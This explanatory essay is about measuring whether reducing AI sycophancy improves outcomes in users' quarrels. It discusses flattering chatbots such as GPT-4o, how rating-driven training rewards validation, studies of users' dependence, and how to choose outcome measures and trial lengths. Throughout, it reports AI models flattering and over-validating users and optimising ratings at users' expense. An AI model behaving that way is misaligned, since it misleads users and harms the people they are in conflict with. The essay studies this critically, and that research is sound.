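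In the live chats, the 95% confidence interval for the affirming AI's effect, relative to the disapproving one, was −0.75 to −0.22 for willingness to make repairs and 0.27 to 0.66 for rated quality, so chance is unlikely to explain either result. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had the disapproving AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had the affirming one. Many participants described the affirming AI as objective or fair, which suggests they didn't notice what was wrong with it. A developer that compared these two versions by ratings and return visits would have released the affirming one.

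These are effects of a single exchange, mostly on what people said they would do. The comparison AI disapproved of users instead of staying neutral, which makes it harder to say how much of the gap comes from flattery. In the live chats, nobody outside the conflict judged who had been at fault, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because a crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects there were larger.

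Ratings also seem to mislead outside such experiments. Anthropic found that users gave above-average ratings to real conversations it had classed as disempowering, meaning they risked weakening the user's own judgement.

### What optimising a rating does

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users' ratings depend on how pleasing an answer is and on how much it benefits the people it affects:

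rating = 0.8 × pleasing + 0.2 × benefit

Suppose a rating gives pleasing a weight of 0.8 and benefit a weight of 0.2, and an update raises pleasing by 0.5 but lowers benefit by 0.2. The rating rises by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36, so the developer sees a clear improvement although the update did harm. With these weights, the rating rises whenever benefit falls by less than four times the gain in pleasing.

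Ratings still rise with benefit. A developer that corrects wrong answers and muddled explanations will raise both pleasing and benefit, so ratings will be a good guide for a while. They can mislead once the developer can raise one by lowering the other. Let *v* be the amount of validation in an answer, meaning how far it tells users that their feelings and actions make sense. Suppose each unit of validation adds one unit of pleasing, while the benefit of validation is *v* − *v*², because a little helps people take in advice and a lot keeps them from considering the other side.

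| Validation | Pleasing | Benefit | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −3.75 | 1.25 |

The rating rises at every step, but benefit peaks at 0.5, has fallen to zero by 1, and is far below zero at 2.5, where the rating is highest. A developer that had studied only the range from 0 to 0.5 would have seen ratings and benefit rise together, and might have built its training on that finding. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people make it a target.

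Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o well before the April update. In a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, people who worked on the model explain that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal science and reasoning tests, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. One person who worked on it called the resulting rise in daily users a "wow" bump.

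The developer can add a penalty for validation to the score it optimises. In the example, a penalty of 0.8 per unit puts the best score exactly where benefit peaks. A penalty of 0.5 leaves too much validation (1.25 units, with a benefit of −0.31), and a penalty of 1 removes all of it, including the part that helped. The developer can't find the right penalty without knowing how validation affects people, which it can't learn from the ratings.

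### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI used a penalty of roughly this kind for GPT-5, its next major model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, down from GPT-4o's 0.145. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI updated the default model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer answers that missed the company's standard for sensitive conversations.

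Meanwhile, OpenAI's commercial need for usage grew. That same October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked employees for "better use of user signals" and set a target of topping LM Arena. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and had adjusted its training to keep that feedback from having too much influence.

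*GPT-5.6* (2026), an August system card from OpenAI, reports tests for emotional reliance and mental health in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model. OpenAI also checked those behaviours in online experiments. The card has no section on sycophancy, although OpenAI announced at the same time, in *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), that the updated model offers useful correction when simply agreeing would not help.

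This is real progress on the model's behaviour, but OpenAI still has to decide how much warmth is too much.

### Complaints

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and testimonials, many with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

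Users protested in April when ChatGPT became more sycophantic, and again in August when it became much less so. OpenAI reversed course within days both times. Complaint counts alone couldn't show which change had made the assistant more honest.

The August release also had drawbacks. Lai studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. Others objected mainly to having no choice. OpenAI later accepted that some users had needed more time to move their work over. A count of complaints combines those from people who lost a tool, people who lost a companion and people who dislike hearing that they are wrong, so someone has to read the complaints to tell them apart.

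Researchers disagree about what users' attachment to GPT-4o shows. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, draws on research about companion apps to suggest that the protests expressed grief at a broken attachment rather than a considered judgement that the new models were less capable. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and treats users' experience as evidence of how a change affected them, which developers should use when they evaluate the change. Both can be right. The grief was a real harm that developers should count, but GPT-4o's constant affirmation may have helped to create the attachment, in which case the model had influenced the people whose reactions were being used to judge the change.

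The people who complain are also a small and unusual group. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure could understate interest in the model, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers. If the percentage covers all users, most of them couldn't choose it.

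Some of the users in most danger send praise. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the Times that the company first noticed the new behaviour through these emails. A tally of complaints and compliments would have counted them as compliments.

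Complaint rates undercount harm to people who don't know that an assistant was involved, such as a sister who quarrels with a user. Before she can complain to the developer, she has to notice the harm and trace it to the assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colder tone annoys 100,000 users. All of them know the cause, and 5% complain, which makes 5,000 complaints. Another update flatters users so much that 200,000 people who quarrel with them don't get a fair hearing. Those people know that the quarrel went badly, but only one in 1,000 finds out that an assistant had a part in it, and one in ten of those complains. The second update produces only 20 complaints, though it harmed twice as many people and arguably harmed them more. Lawsuits are also unlikely to reveal this harm, because families have sued OpenAI after suicides and delusions, but people don't sue over an unfair hearing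 in a family quarrel.

### The case for trusting users

Developers should still consider what users like, because a user knows what she wanted from a conversation and much about her own life that the developer will never see. If the developer overrules her, a few employees are deciding what is good for a billion people. One of the protesters in Lai's study compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who yanks the plate away and tells the child what it wants. OpenAI's testers were right in April 2025, but they relied on taste, and another team's taste might have favoured a model that lectures people. That risk is real, since OpenAI promised to work on "overly cautious or preachy" answers when it announced GPT-4o's retirement.

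Users are good at catching plain failures. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, even though the same signal helped cause the problems with its April update. Users' complaints exposed those problems after the update had passed the offline evaluations and the A/B test. OpenAI has since built a test from past conversations in which users reported factual errors, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in August 2026, made about 60% fewer errors on it than its predecessor.

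These successes involve things a user is well placed to judge. She can often check a date or a piece of code, and she is the one who suffers if it is wrong. She can also tell when flattery becomes absurd. But when she asks about a quarrel with her sister, she knows mainly her own side, and much of the harm from bad advice falls on her sister. Respect for her judgement is a good reason to let her choose which assistant to use and how it talks to her, but not to take her word for how her sister was treated.

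A developer can respond to low ratings without undoing the value change. If thumbs-down votes jump after the quarrel update, it should read the conversations to find out what people disliked. Some will have disliked the tone of the answers and others their content. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied both, and found that people's views of the dispute changed according to whether the reply took their side, but that a warm, human-sounding reply changed them no more than a neutral, machine-like one. If that holds more widely, and if training can make a model warmer without making it more likely to take the user's side, the developer could make the new version kinder in response to the complaints and still have it ask what the sister would say.

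## Choosing outcome measures

A developer that won't judge the quarrel update by ratings needs other measures. In order of distance from the model, the options are its answers, what users say about the quarrel, how well they reason about it, what they do, how the other person experiences it, and how a whole society is doing. Measures near the model are cheap to collect and change soon after an update, but they show little about whether anyone is better off. More distant measures reflect what matters more directly, but many things besides the update affect them.

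Any measure the developer picks should be reliable, meaning that it gives about the same result when nothing real has changed. Researchers check whether two graders agree about the same material, whether answers to the items in a questionnaire rise and fall together, or whether people give similar answers months later. They usually report a number that is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for none beyond chance. Reliability alone isn't enough, because thumbs-up ratings could be perfectly consistent and still measure how much the AI flatters users.

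### The model's answers

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses a test that works for family quarrels, most of which have no agreed verdict to grade an answer against. Researchers describe the same conflict to a model twice, once from each side. Clearing one person puts the other in the wrong, so if the model clears both, its answers contradict each other. For the quarrel update, a researcher would also describe the quarrel as the sister who cancelled and got shouted at. The paper finds that sycophancy differs between the consumer chat product and the API, through which other software uses a model, so a developer should test the version that people use.

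The test is part of the ELEPHANT framework. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier version, which uses a language model to check each answer for habits such as validating the user's feelings or accepting the user's framing of a problem. Across eight models, answers to personal questions validated the user's feelings 76% of the time, compared with 22% for human advisers.

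Validating someone's feelings isn't obviously a fault, and in *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object that ELEPHANT can count deserved warmth as sycophancy. In their benchmark, a simulated user argues with a model over five messages, and a judge model scores sycophancy separately from how well the answers acknowledge what the user shared. When they instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% of scenarios to 7.4%, but its failures to acknowledge people properly rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed that second change. A prompt that asked for both honesty and warmth cut sycophancy to 24.9% without making the model colder, though the researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules. They also found that 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the model's first reply,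 so a test of only that reply would miss most of them.

Human readers also associate warmth with flattery. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people rate chatbots in written conversations. The final scale has eight items covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Readers who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathetic, and they liked excitement. A model's total score could therefore rise just because it had become livelier, so researchers should report the three parts separately.

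Researchers can also give a model moral tests designed for people, as Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu did with four models in *Crocodile Tears*. People find it harder to choose between two sacred values, such as workers' safety and the environment, than between two ordinary ones, but the models rated both kinds of choice about equally hard. A developer can learn about the models from such results, but not about their users, who might ignore even an excellent answer.

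### OpenAI's update for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's October 3, 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how much graded answers can establish. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results from three sources. OpenAI estimated how much less often answers in live traffic fell short of its written standards. Clinicians compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's. An automated grader scored the new GPT-5 model and the previous one on difficult test conversations.

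| Subject | Fall in substandard answers, live traffic | Fall in undesired answers, clinicians | Answers meeting the standard, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 answers) | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 answers) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% (507 answers) | 50% → 97% |

These figures are good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, because all three methods showed a change in the same direction. The size of the change is less certain, because OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its progress, so the scores partly test whether the training worked as designed.

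The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If clinicians found half of the answers undesirable, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. That level of agreement is enough to detect a large improvement, but clinicians could still disagree about many individual answers.

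The figures don't support the claim that people changed, or that the update caused such a change. OpenAI reports nothing about whether users in distress phoned a friend, saw a doctor or recovered. The clinicians' preference is a reason to expect that the result was morally better, but nobody has yet observed how the users fared.

Users with psychosis or mania would be difficult to observe because there are so few of them. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of either in a given week. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else (both figures are invented). Among a million users, it would flag 630 people correctly and about 5,000 wrongly, so a study of flagged users would mostly follow people who had never been ill. A developer could still invite flagged users to a confidential interview and let a clinician decide whom to follow.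 In a later update on recognising risk that builds up over a conversation, OpenAI again cited internal testing and users' preferences.

### What users say

The simplest way to learn about people is to ask them. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to repair a relationship by combining participants' ratings of three statements into one score. The statements were that the person should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so that it doesn't happen again.

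These questions take a minute to answer and were sensitive enough to detect the effect of a single conversation. However, someone can agree that she should apologise and never do it. A system that flatters users could raise the score by telling the user that she is generous and clearly wants peace, because agreeing with the statements would then feel like living up to the compliment. The new version might also mention apologies so often that users learn which answer the developer hopes for.

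### How well users reason

The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which Justin Brienza and colleagues developed, measures habits that the quarrel update is meant to encourage. In the procedure that *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China* describes, people recall a recent conflict and answer questions about what happened and who was there. They then rate from 1 to 5 how much they did each of 21 things, such as double-checking whether their own opinion might be wrong or imagining how the conflict would look to an onlooker. *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts* explains that asking about a concrete event makes it harder for people to flatter themselves than asking whether they are wise in general.

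People's scores correlate only moderately with their scores two years later, perhaps because people reason better about some quarrels than others. A change in one user's score therefore means little, but the average change across thousands of users can still be informative.

There is some reason to want higher scores. *Intellectual humility is reliably associated with constructive responses to conflict* links recognising the limits of one's knowledge, one of the scale's five parts, to better ways of handling disputes. That evidence comes from surveys taken before a training programme began, so it can't show that making people humbler improves how they handle disputes.

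An assistant that keeps calling its users open-minded could raise their self-ratings without changing how they think. Researchers can guard against this by having users read about a new dispute and write the best case for each side without the assistant. Graders who don't know which version of the assistant each user had then score the writing. If users argue well only with the assistant open, they have gained a useful tool but not better judgement.

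Another useful measure is whom people turn to for advice. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants each week how inclined they were to seek advice from their AI system and from people close to them. After three weeks, the preference for people over the AI was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the affirming AI than with the neutral one. This measures only preference, so researchers would still need the unassisted task to find out whether people had become worse at deciding alone.

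### What users do

When a user has quarrelled with her sister, an apology made to the sister is better evidence than one in a letter written for researchers. A researcher can ask the user at the start what she plans to do about the quarrel and by when, then later ask both sisters whether she did it. The answers give a count of promises kept and broken. People who promise little will look reliable on this count, so it also needs to include how much they promised.

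Economists often measure generosity with the dictator game, in which a participant receives some money and decides what share to give to a stranger. The money is real, so appearing generous costs the participant something, but Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) found that such games predict generosity outside the laboratory poorly. Giving a stranger a few dollars also has little to do with other moral behavior, such as forgiving a sister.

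The best measures of conduct record something people do for their own reasons. An experiment in Rwanda used such a measure, and it also shows what researchers can miss when they ask only for opinions.

### A year of radio in Rwanda

In 1994, the Rwandan radio station RTLM encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority during a genocide that killed more than a tenth of the country's population. Ten years later, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced the radio soap opera *New Dawn* to promote reconciliation. It followed two communities that come into conflict, and a young couple from opposite sides who start a youth coalition for peace. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Elizabeth Levy Paluck, 2009) tested the soap opera's effects on listeners.

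Paluck chose 12 communities and matched them in six pairs on characteristics such as education and housing quality. In each pair, she randomly assigned one community to *New Dawn* and the other to a soap opera about health and AIDS. Forty adults took part in each community. Every month for a year, research assistants visited and played four 20-minute episodes to the group. Paluck asked the health listeners not to listen to *New Dawn* until the year was over, and promised them a stereo and recordings of the show in return.

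At the end, researchers asked each person how much they agreed with statements about their beliefs and about social norms, meaning how people do or should behave. They also held group discussions. At a farewell party, they gave each community the stereo and cassettes, suggested that people decide together how to share them, and sat at the back writing down what people said.

*New Dawn* hardly changed personal beliefs. Its listeners were no more likely than listeners to the health programme to believe that mass violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share responsibility, or that marriage between groups brings peace. They were slightly less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma, although *New Dawn* taught that they can.

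Perceived norms did change. Paluck estimates that someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group would have about a 40% chance after a year of listening to *New Dawn*. Listeners were also more willing to say that people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about painful experiences.

Their conduct at the party matched these norms. In the health communities, the first speaker usually proposed handing the stereo to a local official, and the others agreed. In the *New Dawn* communities, someone usually objected, saying, for example, that the group could manage it together. Across the six communities on each side, Paluck's table shows seven dissenting opinions after *New Dawn* and one after the health programme, with the same totals for comments about the group's ability to cooperate. With the two counts combined, the *New Dawn* community scored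 higher in all six pairs. If the programme had no effect, that would happen by chance one time in 64, which fits the probability of 0.02 that Paluck reports.

Six pairs is a small sample, and how people share a stereo is weak evidence of whether they would prevent a massacre. Beliefs may also have seemed not to move because people in both groups already agreed strongly that intermarriage brings peace, averaging about 3.6 out of 4, which left little room for improvement. The blurred line between beliefs and norms could be another reason, since Paluck counted "It is naive to trust" as a norm. Still, researchers who had asked only about the programme's messages would have judged it a failure and missed that people had started to disagree openly, in a country where proverbs advise against doing so.

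The quarrel update could work in the same way, leaving users sure that they were right but changing what they think a decent person does after shouting. Opinions could also change without conduct changing. Experiments have used AI to shift people's moral judgements, but have not shown that those people then treat anyone differently. Researchers should therefore measure opinions, perceived norms and conduct separately rather than infer one from another.

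Rwandans listened together and could see their neighbours react, which Paluck thinks was probably critical to the result. People usually consult an AI assistant alone, so it may do less to change what they think others consider normal.

### What the other person reports

Negotiation researchers already ask both sides how they reached an agreement. Jared Curhan and colleagues published the Subjective Value Inventory in 2006. Its 16 questions, answered on a scale from 1 to 7, include whether the other side listened and whether the process was fair. Researchers could reword the questions slightly for two sisters, but they would have to check the inventory's reliability again for family quarrels.

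It is hard to recruit both people in an argument. *ASIDE* (2026), a small study of a tool for revisiting arguments, recruited ten couples after they had argued. Each partner had to consent separately, and the couple had to be still together and have a saved record of an argument by text message. The study therefore excluded couples who had split up over their argument.

An update that doesn't make outcomes fairer can still look good if it changes who agrees to be interviewed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all quarrels end fairly under both versions of the AI. Under the old version, the other person agrees to an interview after 80% of the fair endings and 40% of the unfair ones, so 67% of the interviews describe a fair ending. Under the new version, people who feel badly treated are angrier to learn that an AI was involved, and only 20% of them agree, while the rate after fair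 endings stays at 80%. Now 80% of the interviews describe a fair ending, although still only half of all quarrels end fairly.

It would be better to recruit pairs before they quarrel, so that who takes part doesn't depend on the quarrel. Siblings, couples, flatmates and colleagues could sign up together, consent separately, and answer a few private questions each month about any disagreement. The researcher would randomly assign each pair to a version of the AI and keep questioning both people even if they stopped speaking to each other. Pairs who volunteer probably get on better than most, so the results would be least informative about the worst relationships.

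Recruiting early also helps keep a user's chatbot use secret. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) describes AI as a covert third party in a relationship, because usually only one partner knows about it. In *ASIDE*, 13 of the 20 participants had used AI tools after conflicts. If a researcher phones the user's sister about last week's quarrel, she learns that the user discussed her with a chatbot. A violent partner who learned this might punish the user. Researchers should ask the user privately whether contact is safe and accept a refusal without asking for a reason. They will then have only the user's account of the most dangerous quarrels, so they should count these separately instead of leaving them out.

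The transcripts also raise a privacy problem, because they contain details of the sister's life that she hasn't given permission to share. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed over three million conversations with automatic classifiers that kept only category labels, so no person read them. This method limits who sees the sister's information, but she still hasn't agreed to the analysis.

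A system that aims to please might also win over the user's sister by writing a moving apology that the user doesn't mean. The apology would have less influence on answers to questions about how the user has behaved since.

### The state of a society

To measure trust, surveys such as the World Values Survey record the share of respondents who say that most people can be trusted rather than that one needs to be very careful. To measure discrimination, researchers send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in Boston and Chicago and reported in 2004 that applications with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. For violence, homicide counts are more dependable than assault counts, because deaths are usually officially recorded and assaults often aren't.

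All of these respond to wages, policing, elections and much else, so a change after a release is, by itself, almost no evidence about the release's effects. A pleasing assistant could also distort some of them. Contented users may give more favorable answers about strangers, and an assistant that soothes a victim instead of suggesting that she call the police lowers recorded violence without lowering actual violence. For a single update about quarrels, social indicators are more useful for detecting possible problems than for judging whether the update was an improvement. A developer might also watch for changes that no standard survey covers, such as people's messages to one another becoming more alike.

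The table sets one instrument from each level side by side.

| Level and instrument | Scoring | Known reliability | How a pleasing system could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: FIGS | Judge model scores each conversation 1–4 for sycophancy | 0.63 agreement with people on fresh conversations | Polite wording hides a missing objection |
| Statements: willingness to repair | Three items, 1–7 | Items consistent (above 0.7) | Praise for generosity makes users agree |
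| Reasoning: Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | 21 items, 1–5 | Items consistent (above 0.9); 0.48 after two years | Users believe they are as open-minded as the assistant tells them |
| Conduct: Paluck's stereo discussion | Count of dissenting and cooperative comments | 0.71 for coding her focus groups, none given for these counts | Users make friendly remarks that cost nothing |
| Other person: Subjective Value Inventory | 16 items, 1–7 | Designed for negotiations; needs a new check for family quarrels | A charming apology stands in for a fair hearing |
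| Society: trust question | Share who trust most people | Fairly stable for whole countries, noisier for one person | Contented people sound more trusting |

### When the same score means different things

A developer with users in a hundred countries will want to compare scores between them. That requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying quality give the same answers whichever group they belong to. A simple model of one answer is:

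answer = starting point + weight × quality

The starting point is how readily people in a country agree with the item regardless of the quality, and the weight is how strongly the quality affects their answer. Suppose people in two countries are equally considerate, at level 2, and the weight is 0.5 in both. If the starting point is 2.0 in one country and 2.6 in the other, the average answers are 3.0 and 3.6. The second country looks more considerate only because its people agree more readily with the item.

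Psychologists use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to measure how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Iurino and Saucier (2020) tested a short form in 27 countries and found that the answers fitted the intended five-part structure poorly. If the items group together differently across countries, the average "authority" score may not measure the same thing in each. For example, the item about children needing to learn respect for authority may bring to mind a grandparent in one place and the police in another.

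*Awe and Wise Reasoning* reports internal consistency of 0.88 in China and 0.93 in the United States for the wise reasoning scale. The items therefore correlate well within each country, but people who reason equally wisely could still score differently on them depending on their country.

A developer also cannot avoid the problem by having a model guess what people would say. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a comparison of models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

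Comparing an update's effects across countries requires fewer assumptions than ranking the countries. If an update raises considerateness by 0.4 in both of the invented countries, the average answer rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in each, because subtracting the old version's score from the new one's cancels out the starting point. The developer can therefore compare the effects if the weights are equal, even when it can't say which country is more considerate.

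Comparing changes in self-ratings corrects for differences in people's standards only if the update doesn't change those standards. A user whose assistant keeps asking about the other side may develop a stricter idea of what listening involves, and rate her own listening lower even though it has improved. To detect this, researchers can have everyone rate the same description of a fictional person. If users of the new version rate that person lower than other users do, their standards have probably changed. Gary King and colleagues (2004) used such descriptions in a survey about political influence. People in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, but adjusting for how they rated the fictional people reversed the order.

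### What to measure for the quarrel update

The criterion registered earlier concerns both people in a quarrel, so neither the model's answers nor the user's opinion can settle it. A small set of measures would cover it:

- **Both people's reports of being heard and treated fairly**, collected separately. This is the main result because it is what the developer said would count as an improvement.
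- **Apologies and promises carried out**, confirmed by both people where contact is safe. Good intentions are easy for a pleasing system to produce.
- **The best case for each side of a new quarrel**, written without the assistant. This shows whether users have learned anything they can use alone.
- **What users think most people they know would do after such a quarrel.** In Rwanda, norms changed when beliefs did not.
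- **A confidential question about fear and dependence**, put to each person alone. Some people give way because they are afraid, and from outside this can look like peace.
- **Separate scores for sycophancy and coldness** in the live product. If people don't change, these scores show whether the model did, and they reveal whether it has become unkind.

The developer should not average these measures into one index, because warmer answers and more apologies could then hide a rise in the number of people who are afraid at home.

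## Choosing how long to wait

Each of these measures can give a different result depending on when researchers take it. On the evening of the quarrel, the woman who shouted at her sister may be annoyed with an assistant that didn't take her side. A month later she may have apologised and feel relieved. Two years later the sisters may be closer than before, or she may have stopped telling her sister anything because she takes her troubles to the assistant. The developer has to decide which point in time to judge by, and it usually has to release its next version long before two years have passed.

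### From minutes to generations

Moods and opinions change first. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single chat with a flattering AI made people less willing to repair a relationship.

Changes in conduct take longer to appear, because people need an occasion to act. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked once with GPT-4o for 20 minutes and reported two to three weeks later what they had done. Of those assigned to discuss their health, career or relationships, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of those assigned to chat about hobbies.

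Friendships and marriages can take months or years to improve or fail, and norms may change as slowly. Paluck played her soap opera in Rwanda for a year before she measured its effect on norms, so nobody knows how soon they began to change. Some effects may appear only in the next generation, among people who had an AI assistant at hand as they learned to handle quarrels in childhood. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so those children have not grown up yet.

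An effect that builds slowly looks small at first. A simple model is:

share of the final effect visible after time *t* = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the half-life, the time the effect takes to reach half its final size. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathers what 26 experts from online platforms and universities know about long-run effects. It reports that when a social media platform changes how it ranks posts, the effect on the number of daily users has a half-life of around a month. A two-week test would then show 29% of the final effect, and a three-month test 88%.

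Suppose a norm about quarrels has a half-life of two years (an invented figure). A three-week trial would show 2% of the final effect. Halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so this trial would need about 2,600 times as many people as one that waited for the full effect. After six months, 16% of the effect would be visible and the trial would need about 40 times as many people, which a developer with a billion users could recruit but few universities could.

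### How an early reading goes wrong

The formula assumes that an effect keeps moving towards its final value, and many effects don't. People sometimes react to a change because it is new. When Pinterest introduced a badging feature, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the long-run gain was 2.5%. One platform in the survey by Sigerson and colleagues discards the first few days of data from its tests for this reason.

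People also get used to things they enjoy, which psychologists call habituation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activations, they made it act warmly and seek a relationship with some participants and act formally with others. After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the formal ones rose by 0.19.

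If both trends had continued in a straight line, the formal versions would have caught up about 12 sessions later. The trends might equally have levelled off, and the trial ended too soon to tell. The trial does show that first impressions overstate how much people will like a warm AI a month later. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most participants chose the affirming AI after exchanging only three messages with each version. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The appeal of affirmation might fade in a similar way to that of warmth, although the two are not quite the same.

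Effects can also decay once people stop using the AI. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who had just discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 points lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. A developer that measured well-being only on the first day would have concluded that advice makes people feel worse. Changed moral opinions can last longer. More than half of the shift that Lyu and colleagues produced remained after two weeks.

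The most serious mistake is to miss a harm that comes later. Facebook switched off some of the rules that pushed low-quality posts down the feed, such as one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. A decision after three or four weeks would have been wrong in both cases.

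Such reversals seem to be rare. Most of the experts thought so, and suspected that published work overrepresents them because they make better stories. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But the experts did expect reversals in some areas, including changes to the quality of content, which the quarrel update resembles. It gives users less of what they enjoy immediately in the hope of something they will value later. The platforms also mainly measured whether people kept using a product, and a test that predicts usage at two months may not predict whether two sisters are speaking after two years.

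### What people were like after a few weeks

Randomised trials have now followed people through repeated conversations with AI, which gives some idea of what grows and what doesn't.

In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt more understood by their AI as the sessions went on, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. This feeling grew faster with the affirming version. But that version's effect on whom people wanted to ask for advice appeared early and then persisted. Over the three weeks, people in the affirming group were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those in the neutral group, though they spent about as much time with others.

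That combination could mean at least two things. People who find their friends less satisfying may start to see less of them, in which case three weeks was too short to catch the harm. Or the slight dissatisfaction may have no further effect. The trial can't show which is right, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would intensify or plateau over months or years. They also registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so someone should replicate the result before a developer relies on it.

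Attachment may grow while enjoyment falls. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, so it may partly reflect that people were about to lose daily access when the trial ended. The warm versions also raised people's wish for future AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation, and a month later the warm versions had no detectable effect on that wish. This suggests that repeated use matters, though people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

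Well-being hardly changed. After a month, the warm and formal versions had the same effect on emotional health, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. That rules out a large average effect within a month. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting gain in well-being from getting personal advice rather than chatting about hobbies. Both groups talked to an AI, so the result doesn't show whether either was better off than people who had talked to nobody. Each person also had only one conversation, so the result doesn't show what a year of advice would do.

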